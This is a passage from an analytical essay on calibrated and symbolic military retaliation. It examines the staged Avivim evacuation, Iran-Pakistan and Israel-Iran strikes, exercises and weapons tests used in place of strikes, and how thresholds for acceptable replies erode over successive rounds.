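With *D* at 6 and *T* at 4, as before, no reply works if he hides none of the damage. If he hides 3 units of it and her public ignores what he says, any reply that does between 6 and 7 units of damage will work. If her public believes half of what he says, the reply must do at least 7.5 to satisfy them but no more than 7 to be tolerable to his public, so again no reply works. Ideally, his public would think the reply had done no damage while hers thought it had done a lot.

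### A staged evacuation at Avivim

In late August 2019, an Israeli air strike near Damascus killed two Hezbollah members. Hezbollah faced the same problem a state would, because its supporters expected revenge but a war with Israel could have ruined it. According to iNFOnews' *Reports*, Israel's army emptied its base at Avivim, near the Lebanese border, and changed how military vehicles used the nearby roads. Lebanese media filmed army vehicles with mannequins in the front seats.

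On 1 September, Hezbollah fired two or three anti-tank missiles at the base and at vehicles. Within minutes, a helicopter was taking soldiers with bandages and fake blood to a hospital in Haifa, where television crews filmed them on stretchers. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF smokescreen helps contain Hezbollah attack* reports that the army had planned the decoy in advance. For two hours the army confirmed the missile hits but would not discuss casualties. When a cabinet minister, Yoav Gallant, told a radio station that there were no casualties, someone apparently told him to stop talking to the media.

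Space War's *Israel ruse in spotlight after Lebanon flare up* reports that Hezbollah announced it had destroyed a vehicle, "killing and wounding those inside". Israel fired about 100 shells into Lebanon and hurt nobody. According to Ynet, the Israeli army denied any casualties only after Hezbollah claimed to have wounded four soldiers, and Hezbollah said the event was over as far as it was concerned.

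A retaliating state usually has to exaggerate the effects of its own strike, but here Israel did so for it. Israeli commanders knew the casualties were false, so they had no reason to avenge them. But the Israeli public also saw the stretchers, and might have demanded a much heavier response if the army had stayed silent until the next day.

Israeli media reported the ruse hours later, after the fighting had stopped, and Netanyahu boasted late that day that his forces had not suffered even a "scratch". A few days later, the army's spokesman, Ronen Manelis, said on stage that the faked evacuation had confused Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, for two hours and allowed the incident to end as it did (Magid, in *IDF spokesman boasts staged 'rescue' of troops duped Hezbollah*). Hezbollah still did not fire again. It kept insisting that it had scored a direct hit and broadcast its own film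 of the attack. Amal Saad, a Hezbollah expert at the Lebanese University, suggested in The National's *Did Israel stage its Hezbollah border attack casualties* that Israel could have invented the story of the ruse to save face. Hezbollah's supporters could therefore go on believing that soldiers had really been wounded.

Manelis had an interest in crediting his own unit, and no public evidence shows what Nasrallah believed. There were also other pressures to end the exchange. Lebanon's prime minister had asked the United States and France to intervene, and UN peacekeepers were in contact with all sides.

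The outcome also depended on luck. Israeli authorities first indicated that the vehicle was empty, but later reports said five soldiers were inside. The missiles exploded next to it, and shrapnel punctured a tyre. *IDF probe into Hezbollah missile attack finds soldiers violated orders* (Limor, 2019) reports that the soldiers had driven through a restricted area against orders and narrowly survived. The chief of staff found a "severe operational error" and censured two officers, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF finds 'severe operational error' in Avivim attack* (2019). If either missile had landed a little closer, Netanyahu would have faced the coming election with five soldiers dead.

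### Iran and Pakistan, January 2024

On 16 January 2024, Iran attacked what it said were bases of Jaish al-Adl, a Sunni militant group, inside Pakistan. Pakistan said the attack killed two children, according to DW's *Pakistan says Iran airstrikes killed 2 children* (2024). Two days later, Pakistan struck what it called "terrorist hideouts" in south-eastern Iran. Iranian media reported at least nine deaths, according to DW.

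Pakistan's reply killed nine people, so it was closer to an in-kind reprisal than to the president's strike on an empty ridge. Iran could absorb it largely because, according to Iranian reports, none of the dead were Iranian, though they included three women and four children. In *Transcript of the Press Briefing by the Spokesperson* (2024), Pakistan's foreign ministry described the targets as "Pakistani-origin terrorists" sheltering in Iran. Iran's foreign ministry condemned an "unbalanced and unacceptable drone attack on non-Iranian villagers" in *The Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2024). It could protest without telling Iranians that Pakistan had killed their compatriots. If the dead had been Iranian border guards, Iran would have found it much harder not to retaliate.

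Both governments played down the quarrel. On the day of its attack, Pakistan called Iran "a brotherly country" (*Operation Marg Bar Sarmachar*, 2024). Iran's statement contrasted Pakistan's "friendly and brotherly government" with the armed groups on its soil, and presented Iran's own first strike as a normal duty of its border forces. Tehran had first demanded an explanation, and the friendlier language came in a later press release, according to Dawn's *Iran stresses 'brotherly relations' following Pakistan's retaliatory strikes over airspace violation*.

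Iran also had a military reason to stop. According to DW, Pakistani security sources said their forces were on "extremely" high alert and would respond forcefully to any further "misadventure". But the quick repair of relations suggests that neither side wanted the quarrel. The two foreign ministers spoke the day after Pakistan's strikes. On 22 January, they agreed in a *Joint Press Statement of the Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (2024) that ambassadors could return by the 26th and that Iran's foreign minister would visit on the 29th. Iran's ambassador was back in Islamabad on the 26th, according to China Daily's *Ambassadors back to their posts as Iran-Pakistan ties improve* (2024). Israel and Iran had no friendly relations to restore when they exchanged strikes three months later, so they had to rely on saying very little.

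### "Take the win"

Israel bombed Iran's embassy compound in Damascus on 1 April 2024, and Iran replied with drones and missiles on 13 April. Iran had said through intermediaries that it would hit only military targets and moderate the attack "so as not to elicit an Israeli counterstrike", according to JNS's *NYT*. Israeli officials still thought Iran meant to get through their defences. Israel then had to decide whether to leave the attack unanswered.

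President Joe Biden urged Israel to let Iran's reply end the exchange. "You got a win. Take the win," he told Netanyahu by phone, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2024). He also said that the United States would neither join nor support an attack on Iran. Biden was offering Netanyahu a way to claim victory without striking again, since Israel and its partners had already shot down nearly everything Iran had launched.

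Netanyahu followed part of the advice. Bergman and Kingsley, citing Israeli and Western officials in *Israel Planned Bigger Attack on Iran, but Scaled it Back*, report that Israel had planned to bomb several military targets across Iran, including some near Tehran. After the call, Netanyahu opposed immediate retaliation. Foreign governments kept asking Israel not to respond at all, then signalled that they would accept an attack that let Iran move on without losing face.

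On 19 April, Israeli aircraft outside Iran's airspace fired a few missiles at an air-defence site near Isfahan, while small drones confused the defenders. One missile hit, and an Israeli official told Bergman and Kingsley that the air force deliberately destroyed a second in mid-air to limit the damage, though a Western official said it might have malfunctioned. Israel was answering an Iranian attack, so Iran now had to decide whether to let the reply stand without retaliating.

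*Assessing Israel's Strike on Iran*, by the American think tank CSIS, concludes that the strike probably destroyed one radar belonging to an S-300, Iran's most advanced air-defence system. This was more damage than Israel had suffered on 13 April, but Iran appeared to have replaced the radar within a day. It was also the shortest-range radar at the site, used to guide interceptors, not to search for approaching aircraft. Iran could still see whether more jets were coming, so it had less reason to fear that this was the start of a bigger attack and to fire its own missiles before losing them.

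Iranian officials mentioned the drones but not the missiles. The foreign minister said that "mini-drones" had caused no damage or casualties. A senior official told Reuters that Iran had received no external attack and that the discussion leaned "more towards infiltration" (Hafezi and Mackenzie (2024), in *Iran signals no plan to retaliate against Israel after drone attack*). This wording mattered because Iran had warned Israel that it would respond severely to any attack on its territory, and the threat did not apply if "infiltrators" had flown a few drones from inside the country. Israel said nothing officially, so Iranian officials did not have to contradict an Israeli claim.

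In *Facing Off and Saving Face*, Austin Carson found a similar arrangement in the Korean War. Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft, and the American government knew but did not tell its public. Publicity would have embarrassed Moscow, but it would also have led Americans to demand a wider war. In what Carson calls tacit collusion, each side hides what the other is doing because it fears what its own public might demand, and neither needs trust or an agreement to do so. He borrows Goffman's image of a backstage, where rivals can break the rules without an audience demanding a response.

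After the strike at Isfahan, American officials confirmed Israel's role to the press almost immediately, and anyone who followed foreign news knew who had fired. The denial could still work if, as O'Neill argues about humiliation, a blow does less damage when it isn't common knowledge. Iranians might suspect Israel, but no government had publicly told them that it was responsible. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in The Iran Primer's *Limited Strike by Israel, Muted Response from Iran*, similarly thought that Israel had stayed within "the grey zone of covert operations", which allowed Iran to absorb the attack. Iran had done something similar after earlier drone attacks on its military sites, when it sometimes said that it did not know whose drones they were.

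### Who pays for absorbing a strike

A leader who absorbs a strike may look weak, and rivals at home have reason to say so. While Iran's weapons were still in the air on 13 April, two members of Israel's war cabinet, Benny Gantz and Gadi Eisenkot, argued for an immediate counterattack. Mead, in *Israel Shouldn't Take Win Against Iran*, wrote that following Biden's advice would be "political suicide" for Netanyahu. CSIS thought Netanyahu had gained support at home and abroad for his measured response. That is some evidence that a small strike was politically safe, but he never tried doing nothing, so Mead could still be right.

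Pressure from an ally can give a leader political cover, as it did for Schmidt at Bonn, but it may stop doing so once it becomes public. The press reported Biden's words within hours. A critic quoted in JNS's *Biden reportedly tells Netanyahu Israel should see self defense as win* argued that the leak had made an Israeli response more likely, presumably because restraint would now look like obedience. Western governments also offered Israel some compensation by tightening sanctions on Iran.

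The retaliating state can also help by giving the other leader a reason to stop that his own public will accept. In *Untying Hands*, Quek (2021) tested whether a state can reduce the public disapproval its opponent would face for backing down. He compared threatening the opponent, reassuring it, and appealing to a norm that it should stay out.

Respondents in the United States read a version of Tomz's story, in which the president threatens to drive out an invading army and then sends no troops. Before that ending, five of the six groups read one extra statement from the invader, the head of the United Nations or military experts. Everyone then rated the president's handling of the crisis and its effect on America's reputation. The appendix to *Untying Hands* gives the estimates for 1,531 respondents, relative to the group that read no extra statement.

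| Statement | Speaker | Effect on approval | Effect on perceived reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening would be very costly for the United States (counterthreat) | Invader | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| The invader will cooperate on regional stability after the war (reassurance) | Invader | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| The conflict concerns only the two countries (normative framing) | Invader | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Intervening unilaterally would be inappropriate | UN secretary-general | 0.55 | 0.53 |
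| Intervening would be very costly | Military experts | 0.51 | 0.32 |

These are coefficients from an ordered logit model, a method for analysing ratings on a scale. A coefficient *b* multiplies the odds of a more favourable rating by *eᵇ*, so normative framing roughly doubled the odds and the other two strategies raised them by about 60 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of people would have approved of the president without any statement. About 46 per cent would then approve after normative framing, and about 41 per cent after either a counterthreat or a reassurance.

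All five statements clearly raised approval, but the standard errors are about 0.16, so normative framing's apparent lead over the other strategies could be due to chance. Its effect on reputation was weaker and less certain. People may have accepted that the president had a decent reason to stay out but still thought the country looked worse for it.

It may not matter much whether the warning comes from the opponent. Military experts' warnings of harm helped the president's approval about as much as an invader's threat to inflict it. Perhaps people mainly want a reason for restraint and don't much mind who provides it, in which case a mediator could provide one with less risk. A threat from the enemy is the riskiest option, since Quek and Johnston found that American threats could make the Chinese public more hostile. Such a threat may make people less willing to let a leader back down,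 even if it helps excuse him once he has.

Iran's closing declaration of April 2024, with its legal claim and its warning, contained something like all three strategies. But the respondents in Quek's experiment had not just seen a missile attack on their own country. They also all read about a president who backed down, so the experiment could not measure how much of his audience cost remained after the statement.

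If the first striker had promised his public that nobody was hurt and a funeral then proved him wrong, no statement would help much. Suppose the two soldiers who stayed behind at the radar post have died and the neighbour hides it. Their families and comrades know. Once the news is out, he has to explain both the deaths and the lie, and the president may already have celebrated hitting an empty ridge. The Israeli army had a milder version of this problem with its first account of the vehicle at Avivim, and it faced questions about public trust even though nobody had been hurt. A government can avoid being caught in a lie by saying nothing about casualties for the first few hours, though rumours may spread in the meantime.

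The recipient may be tempted to mock the reply to reassure people at home. A leader who says "They did no damage" tells them they have nothing to avenge, but also tells the other side's public that its revenge failed. Netanyahu took this risk with his "scratch" remark, as did Manelis when he boasted about fooling Nasrallah and Iran's foreign minister when he accused Israel's supporters of trying "to make victory out of their defeat". None of these remarks restarted the fighting. Hezbollah's supporters had their own film and little reason to believe Netanyahu, while Israel had made no official claim about Isfahan for Iran to ridicule. A leader who had just announced on television that the aggressor had been punished would be easier to provoke.

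Ridicule can also come from the retaliating side. On the morning of the Isfahan strike, Israel's far-right national security minister, Itamar Ben Gvir, posted one word, translated as "feeble" or "weak". He was attacking his own government's caution, but he also came close to confirming that the strike was Israeli while other officials were under a gag order. The opposition leader, Yair Lapid, said that any other prime minister would have dismissed him that morning. Iranian officials kept talking about infiltrators even after the post.

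## Exercises, weapons tests and technology unveilings in place of a strike

The president could spare the neighbour's leader much of this trouble by not firing at his country. She could hold a naval exercise off his coast, test a missile over open water, or unveil a new weapon. Each would be a substitute, meaning a visible act that answers an injury without attacking the party that caused it. In the model of the acceptable range, a substitute does no harm, so *r* is zero and the neighbour has little to tolerate. The difficulty is that people at home who wanted a reply of 6 have to settle for a display.

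Four questions help to judge whether a substitute could work.

- Do people at home see it as an answer?
- Does the other side connect it with the injury?
- What harm could it do by accident?
- Can the government repeat it without making it bigger?

| The president's option | Seen as an answer at home | Connected with the raid abroad | Possible accident | Repeatable at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
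| Naval exercise off the neighbour's coast | Probably, if television shows it | Yes, if it starts soon and officials explain it | A collision, a stray shell, or a false alarm about an invasion | Yes, but it becomes less newsworthy |
| Missile test over open water | Probably | Only if she seldom tests missiles | A missile off course, or a false alarm | Yes, but it starts to look routine |
| Unveiling of a new weapon or device | Only if people admire the achievement | Hard to tell | Almost none | Only with something newer |

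A routine exercise or weapons test is a safer substitute for a strike than an unusual one, but it sends a weaker message. If a president orders a missile test every month, another launch after a raid will alarm nobody, and few people will see it as retaliation.

### Backing up instead of backing down

An audience-cost experiment published by Erik Lin-Greenberg in 2019 described a president who replaced a threatened invasion with a less hawkish policy, such as air strikes or economic sanctions. Lin-Greenberg found that this substitution, which he called "backing up," reduced the disapproval a leader faced for not carrying out the threat.

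In the terms used earlier for Kertzer and Brutger's work, the audience cost is *S* − *E*, the gap in approval between staying out and making an empty threat. If *W* is the president's approval when he threatens and then uses a substitute, the substitute removes a share of that cost equal to

(*W* − *E*) / (*S* − *E*).

In the earlier invented example, *S* was 60 per cent and *E* was 44, a gap of 16 points. If *W* were 54, the substitute would remove 10 of those points, or about 63 per cent of the gap.

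Lin-Greenberg's result is encouraging for a leader who wants to do less than she promised, but it is only indirect evidence about exercises and tests, because air strikes and sanctions both hurt the other country and a missile fired into the sea does not. A citizen who wants the neighbour to suffer might accept sanctions but reject a naval exercise. After forty deaths at the fuel plant, people might also see the exercise as backing down.

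### Do exercises provoke the other side?

Most statistical research on the subject concerns joint exercises, in which two or more countries train together. Kuo and Blankenship (2022) calculate in *Deterrence and Restraint* that a joint exercise begins somewhere in the world every 8.9 days on average. Using data from 1973 to 2003, they found that joint exercises in general did not escalate conflicts, and that exercises between allies made escalation less likely.

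Their explanation is partly about what an opponent can infer from an exercise. Blankenship (2022), in *Will NATO Military Exercises Deter Russian Expansion?*, points out that countries unlikely to fight side by side often train together, so an exercise alone is weak evidence that they would. An alliance makes the commitment clearer and gives the partners some means of restraining one another. If the president held her exercise with a treaty ally, the neighbour would have more reason to think the ally would defend her, and the ally could insist on keeping the ships away from the neighbour's ports.

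Studies of Korea disagree about whether military exercises provoke the North. The United States and South Korea have trained together regularly since 1976, and North Korea routinely calls the exercises a rehearsal for invasion. In *War Games*, D'Orazio (2012) used software to extract events from news reports and counted North Korea's hostile words and acts each week from 1998 to 2010. Hostile acts ranged from displays of force to fighting. He compared ordinary weeks with the weeks of an exercise, the two weeks before it and the two weeks after it. He made these comparisons separately for words and acts, and for those aimed at the United States and at South Korea, which gave twelve comparisons in all.

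Ten of the twelve showed no clear change. The exceptions were hostile acts towards the United States, which rose by an estimated 59 per cent during exercises, and hostile acts towards South Korea, which rose by about 71 per cent in the two weeks before them. North Korea could react early because the allies announce their exercises in advance. D'Orazio concluded that North Korea does not systematically escalate. He argued that it is hostile so often that its response to an exercise looks much like its normal behaviour, and that the press reports its threats more eagerly during exercises.

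He may understate the evidence against him. The increase towards South Korea is nearly three times its standard error. If exercises made no difference, twelve independent comparisons would produce a result that extreme only about one time in twenty. The increase towards the United States could be luck, since an apparent effect or two is expected by chance among twelve comparisons. Both increases came from the larger or more unusual exercises, for which the estimated number of hostile acts roughly doubled.

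Bernhardt and Sukin (2021), in *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula*, used newer data and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that North Korea systematically responds to exercises with aggression, including missile and nuclear tests, and responds more strongly to more threatening exercises. CSIS's *Exactly How Provocative are U.S.-ROK Military Exercises?* gives the example of March 2015, when North Korea fired two short-range missiles into the sea a few hours before the annual exercises began. North Korea, too, was using a weapons test in place of a strike.

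These findings can be reconciled because a government can protest, or fire missiles into the sea, without moving closer to an attack. Exercises could therefore raise tension in Korea without escalating conflicts in the sense Kuo and Blankenship measured. D'Orazio's larger estimates also point in the same direction as Bernhardt and Sukin's. On this evidence, the president should expect a large exercise to bring some hostile response but probably not a war.

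However, none of the studies isolates exercises held in response to another state's actions. Most Korean exercises follow an annual calendar, so their dates don't depend on what North Korea has just done. This helps researchers but makes the exercises poor models of retaliation. D'Orazio counted only four that reacted to a North Korean act, too few to test separately.

All four exercises took place in 2010, after North Korea sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*. One of them, Invincible Spirit, was a joint American and South Korean exercise that July. South Korea's response to the sinking is the closest Korean parallel to the president's situation, because the country had lost sailors and answered without a strike. In November, after a South Korean live-fire drill near the island of Yeonpyeong, North Korean artillery shelled the island and killed four people. One case cannot show whether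 the exercises provoked the shelling or merely failed to prevent it, but South Korea's restraint did not protect it from another attack.

### China's exercises around Taiwan

China held its best-known series of exercises in response to a political visit, not an attack. In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The main exercises began the day after she left, so Chinese forces did not risk hitting her aircraft. They fired ballistic missiles into the sea around the island, and Japan said five had landed in its exclusive economic zone. The American government postponed a routine intercontinental missile test that week to avoid adding to the tension.

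China responded similarly the next year, after Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, met Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy. Chinese forces held a live-fire drill and simulated strikes on Taiwan, according to "Joint Implications" in *per Concordiam*.

China's Justice Mission 2025 exercise is the best documented. It began on 29 December 2025, about two weeks after the United States announced a record $11.1 billion arms package for Taiwan. *Creeping Closer*, by Reed, Connell and Walberg, traces it almost hour by hour. Taiwan's defence ministry counted 89 aircraft and 28 ships on the first day. On the second day, China fired at least 27 rockets from the mainland into the waters north and south of the island.

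For the public at home, the Chinese military released film of the launches and posters of missiles plunging towards Taiwan. It also published footage that it said came from a drone close to Taipei, but Taiwan's defence ministry replied that no drone had entered its airspace. If the ministry is right, the Chinese military exaggerated what it had done in place of a strike, much as Iran exaggerated its strike on Al Udeid. No published survey shows whether Chinese viewers considered the response adequate, though Weiss and Dafoe's finding that Chinese respondents approve of bluster suggests that many did.

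The link to the arms sale was obvious, but Chinese officials did not always state it. Reed and colleagues report that Chinese officials presented the exercise as a punishment for the sale. The official statements in the transcripts that Connell (2026) collected in *Weekly PRC Media Review* are more guarded. The foreign ministry's spokesman called the drills a "stern punishment" for Taiwanese separatists. When a Reuters reporter asked whether the sale had triggered them, and whether "external interference forces" meant the United States, he answered neither question and repeated that China would respond firmly to anyone who crossed the line. This left Washington free to treat the exercise as no concern of its own, and President Trump said he wasn't worried.

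The United States made the arms sale, but Taiwan faced China's rockets. Taiwan's position resembled Qatar's in June 2025, except that China was also trying to frighten Taiwan. Reuters (2025) reported that Taiwan responded with a defence exercise, deploying soldiers and displaying American-made equipment.

China showed some restraint. Five of its eight exercise zones overlapped Taiwan's territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast, but Reed and colleagues found that no Chinese ship entered those waters. Ten rockets reportedly landed 12 to 24 nautical miles from the coast, closer than in any earlier drill. China announced one of the zones only by radio, so a merchant captain who relied on published navigation warnings could have sailed into it.

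It is doubtful that China can repeat such an exercise without enlarging it. Reed and colleagues call this one the fifth and most significant since Pelosi's visit, and The Aviationist (2025) judged that it covered a broader area than similar earlier drills. But the growth was uneven, since China used a large amphibious assault ship in such an exercise for the first time but sent no aircraft carrier, although it had sent one in 2023.

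### An answer that is also training

The main objection to treating such exercises as replies is that armed forces need them anyway. When the December exercise began, a Chinese military spokesman said it would test the joint combat capabilities of the forces taking part (Zhao, 2025, *PLA conducts training exercises around Taiwan, issues warning to 'Taiwan separatists'*). When it ended, another spokesman said it had "fully tested" them (ANI, 2025, *China ends exercise Justice Mission 2025 around Taiwan*). The Institute for the Study of War (2025) concluded that China had rehearsed parts of a campaign to isolate Taiwan and used the rehearsal to add political pressure.

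A government can also present a planned exercise as a response to a recent grievance, so timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation. Beijing held five large exercises in the roughly 1,240 days after August 2022. If their dates were random, the chance of one starting within two weeks after the arms sale would be only about 5 per cent, which makes the timing look deliberate. But Beijing has many grievances over Taiwan. If ten events a year were serious enough to serve as a reason, and they too fell at random, an exercise would have about a one-in-three chance of starting within two weeks after one of them.

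Chinese state media described the exercise as a sudden "cold start", while Taiwan's defence ministry said its intelligence agencies had noticed unusual activity several days earlier. China may have decided on the exercise just after the arms sale, or it may have planned it months before and waited for an occasion.

Even if the president sincerely means an exercise as a substitute for a strike, it also trains her forces. A fleet that practises a blockade gets better at blockades, whereas firing a missile at an empty ridge only uses up the missile. The neighbour may tolerate the exercise this week and have more to fear from her navy next year. He also has to consider that an exercise might be cover for an attack. In February 2022, Russian troops who had been exercising in Belarus took part in the invasion of Ukraine.

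Exercises can also change what counts as normal. Reed and colleagues think China is making its military presence near Taiwan routine. In their view, it uses large exercises to punish particular acts and keeps up daily pressure regardless. If so, ending an exercise does not restore the earlier situation, and Taiwan has less warning when ships gather around it.

A government can cancel an exercise, but not a strike. Korea Economic Institute's *One Piece of a Larger Puzzle* notes that Washington and Seoul suspended their largest exercise, Team Spirit, in four years of the 1990s while they dealt with North Korea's nuclear programme. 38 North's *Large-Scale Exercises on the Korean Peninsula* (2019) recounts that Trump, after his Hanoi summit with Kim Jong Un, defended stopping large exercises as a way to save money and reduce tension. Critics of such a concession worry about losing readiness,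 which is also what gives an opponent reason to fear the exercises.

### A "test" that struck a city

On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. That evening, President Vladimir Putin said on television that Russia had tested the missile in combat conditions in response to Ukraine's use of American and British long-range missiles against Russian territory.

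Between Russia and Ukraine, which had fired the long-range missiles, the launch was another strike. But Putin also blamed the United States and Britain, which had supplied the missiles and allowed Ukraine to use them in this way, and he attacked neither. For Washington, the attack on Ukraine was a demonstration in place of a strike.

Putin's speech connected the launch with the injury more plainly than Chinese spokesmen did in 2025. The risk of an accident was much greater, because the Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads and radar can't show what is inside. Russia gave the United States brief notice through a channel meant to reduce nuclear risks. Ukrainian officials later said the missile had carried dummy warheads, and it seems to have done limited damage. That is some evidence of restraint, though people in Dnipro could not have known it during the strike.

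Russia fired another Oreshnik missile in January 2026, at western Ukraine, and said it was retaliating for a drone attack on one of Putin's residences. Ukraine denied that the attack had happened. This repeated Russia's earlier response without clearly escalating it. But Russia was already bombing Ukraine regularly, and a state at peace could not expect to be believed if it called a strike on a foreign city a test.

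### A phone launched during a visit

The Chinese phone maker Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was in China. Her department administers the export controls that had cut Huawei off from advanced chips. Within days, the Canadian company TechInsights took a phone apart and found a processor that the Chinese firm SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process, which the controls were supposed to prevent.

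The release date is the main evidence that anyone intended the phone as an answer. Huawei skipped the usual launch event, which made the timing look stranger, but it gave a commercial reason, saying it was thanking customers for 100 million Mate phone shipments. Washington had announced Raimondo's visit only about a week earlier, and a phone takes far longer than that to design and manufacture, so at most someone chose or moved the release date. No public document shows that Huawei or the Chinese government did so because of her visit.

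Much of what people now cite as proof that Huawei timed the phone's release to Raimondo's visit came afterwards. Chinese internet users made mock advertisements with her as the phone's ambassador. She told a congressional committee that September that the release during her visit had upset her, but that she had seen no evidence that China could make chips like the phone's in large numbers. These reactions show that people in both countries connected the phone with the export controls, but not that Huawei planned the timing. If a company released an AI model on a similarly significant date, its intent would be just as uncertain.

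As a substitute, Huawei's phone was popular with the Chinese public and put nobody in physical danger. But it also showed Washington what SMIC could make, and some members of Congress called for tighter controls. Huawei would also have struggled to repeat the effect, because another phone would have needed a better chip to surprise anyone.

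## Why symbolic retaliation can grow from one round to the next

Suppose the president's strike on the ridge works, and the neighbour leaves it unanswered. A year later, the neighbour's aircraft destroy another of her plants. She could fire a dozen missiles at the same ridge, but her public has seen that reply before, and it didn't keep the aircraft away. Many people will now want something bigger. In this process, called threshold erosion, acts once treated as grave become ordinary, so the next reply must be larger to count.

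### How the acceptable range can close

In the acceptable-range model, threshold erosion raises *D*, the least harm that people at home will accept. Suppose the president's public believes an exaggeration, *x*, of 3, and the neighbour ignores it, so *k* is 0. Her strike must then do at least *D* − 3 in harm, but no more than the neighbour's tolerance, *T*.

| Round | *D* | Least harm the public accepts | Replies that work if *T* stays at 4 | Replies that work if *T* rises by 1 each round |
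|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | exactly 4 | 4 to 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | none | 5 to 6 |

If *T* stays at 4, the president has some leeway in the first round, none in the second, and no reply that works in the third. She could make a third-round reply work by convincing her public of an exaggeration of 4, but people may trust her claims less after hearing them in the first two rounds.

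The neighbour's public may also get used to being hit. If *T* rises as fast as *D*, the president can always find a reply that works, but each one does more harm than the last. The two governments could then exchange increasingly heavy attacks for years without either deciding to start a full-scale war.

### Four reasons for a larger reply

People judge a reply partly by comparing it with the last one. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*, Iran's attack of April 2024 was its first direct strike on Israeli territory, so Iranians could see the launch itself as remarkable. A second launch could not have the same effect. But no published survey appears to have followed one public through several rounds, so the rise in *D* is inferred from what governments did.

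Some evidence suggests that elites can stop accepting restraint. On 7 March 2026, a week into the war with the United States and Israel, President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries for what he called "fire at will" attacks and said the armed forces had orders to stop them. Iranian politicians and media figures criticised him the same day, according to Iran International's *Pezeshkian grilled after apologizing for 'fire at will' strikes on neighbors* (2026). But a week of bombing may have hardened their views more than any memory of earlier retaliation.

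The side that struck first may also read restraint as weakness and expect to suffer little for its next raid. After Iran's strike on Al Udeid, Michael Eisenstadt argued in a Washington Institute analysis that people had greatly overstated the danger of all-out war, because Iran's priority was to avoid one. In Dialogue Initiatives' *The Limits of Coercion*, the political scientist Sahar Razavi writes that before the 2026 war Washington expected the Iranian government to be close to collapse. Neither source shows that American leaders based their view on the size of Iran's retaliation, and mass protests and military losses also made Iran look weak.

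The retaliating state can draw a similar lesson from its own restraint. Razavi says Iranian leaders came to believe their enemies were exploiting Iran's restraint, because Israel had attacked in June 2025 while Iran was negotiating with the United States. A leader who believes this wants her next reply to frighten the enemy, which a strike on an empty ridge won't do.

Both armed forces also learn from each exchange how to defeat the other's weapons. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that Iran's restraint in 2024 and 2025 fitted a strategy of holding back its best options while it studied how American and Israeli defences responded. Razavi notes that Iran later damaged or destroyed radars at American bases across the region. This improvement is evidence that Iran learned, but not that it held back in order to learn, because it would have learned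 as much from a serious attack that failed.

Learning makes a restrained strike harder to design. Suppose the president aims at a defended base where each hit does 1 unit of harm, so she needs 3 or 4 hits. If she fires 40 missiles and each has a 10 per cent chance of getting through, she has about a 41 per cent chance of scoring 3 or 4 hits and a 37 per cent chance of scoring more. If her engineers have improved the missiles more than she realises, and each has a 20 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of more than 4 hits rises to about 92 per cent. If the neighbour has improved his interceptors instead, she may hit nothing and decide to fire 80 missiles next time.

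A leader can also commit herself to retaliating by announcing a doctrine. Like a televised promise of revenge, a doctrine raises *D*, but it does so for every future raid rather than just one.

Iranian officials made many such announcements before the 2026 war. President Trump was sending forces to the Gulf and had suggested he might order a limited strike to make Iran "negotiate a fair deal", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*. On 28 January, Ali Shamkhani, a senior adviser to the supreme leader, wrote that "the limited strike is an illusion" and that Iran would treat any American attack as the start of a war, JNS reports. On 9 February, Mohammad-Javad Larijani, a former adviser, said "we are not looking to respond tit for tat" and that Iran would go after the roots of the American presence in the region, according to Iran International's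 *US must brace for coffins of fallen troops in DC* (2026).

Commanders said much the same as the advisers Larijani and Shamkhani. Vatanka (2026), in *Iran considers its response to potential renewed US-Israeli strikes*, quotes the armed forces' chief of staff, Abdolrahim Mousavi, as saying that Iran had adopted an "offensive doctrine". Iran's Defence Council said that it no longer felt limited to responding after an attack. Vatanka also points out that Iran had often made extreme threats and then acted cautiously, so Washington had some reason to discount the new ones.

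### Iran's replies from April 2024 to the 2026 war

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel launched a much larger attack than the limited strike Trump had mentioned. They bombed military and nuclear sites across Iran and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran responded in a way it never had before.

| Iran's reply | Weapons | Notice | Targets | Deaths | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
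| 13 April 2024, against Israel | About 300 drones and missiles | Clear signals well in advance | Military sites, by Iran's account | None | A small Israeli strike near Isfahan |
| 1 October 2024, against Israel | 180 to 200 ballistic missiles | Much less than in April | Sites in Israel | Two, by Tallis's count | A larger Israeli strike on air defences and missile factories |
| 13–24 June 2025, against Israel | Repeated salvos of missiles and drones | None known | Sites in Israel, including a power station and a refinery | More than two dozen civilians | A ceasefire on 24 June |
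| 23 June 2025, against the United States | 14 ballistic missiles, by Iran's count | Hours | A nearly empty base in Qatar | None | The same ceasefire |
| From 28 February 2026, against both | Thousands of missiles and drones | General threats in the weeks before | Israel, American bases, and Gulf cities, airports and energy sites | At least 13 American troops; no full count of civilians | A truce on 7 April |

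Iran's replies grew unevenly, and it seems to have scaled them separately for each enemy. Its replies to Israel grew more deadly each time. Its strike on the American base at Al Udeid in June 2025 was smaller and signalled more clearly in advance than its attack on Israel eight months earlier, and milder than the salvos it was firing at Israel that same week. Iran also took less risk of killing anyone at Al Udeid than it had at Ain al-Asad in 2020, and then went to war with the United States. Threshold erosion fits Iran's replies to Israel much better than its replies to the United States.

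In CSIS's *Iran's War Strategy*, published in the war's third week, the analyst Mona Yacoubian argues that in 2026 Iran gave up calibrated retaliation for "unbridled escalation". She divides this into horizontal escalation, which spreads a war to more places, and vertical escalation, by which she means hitting more serious kinds of targets.

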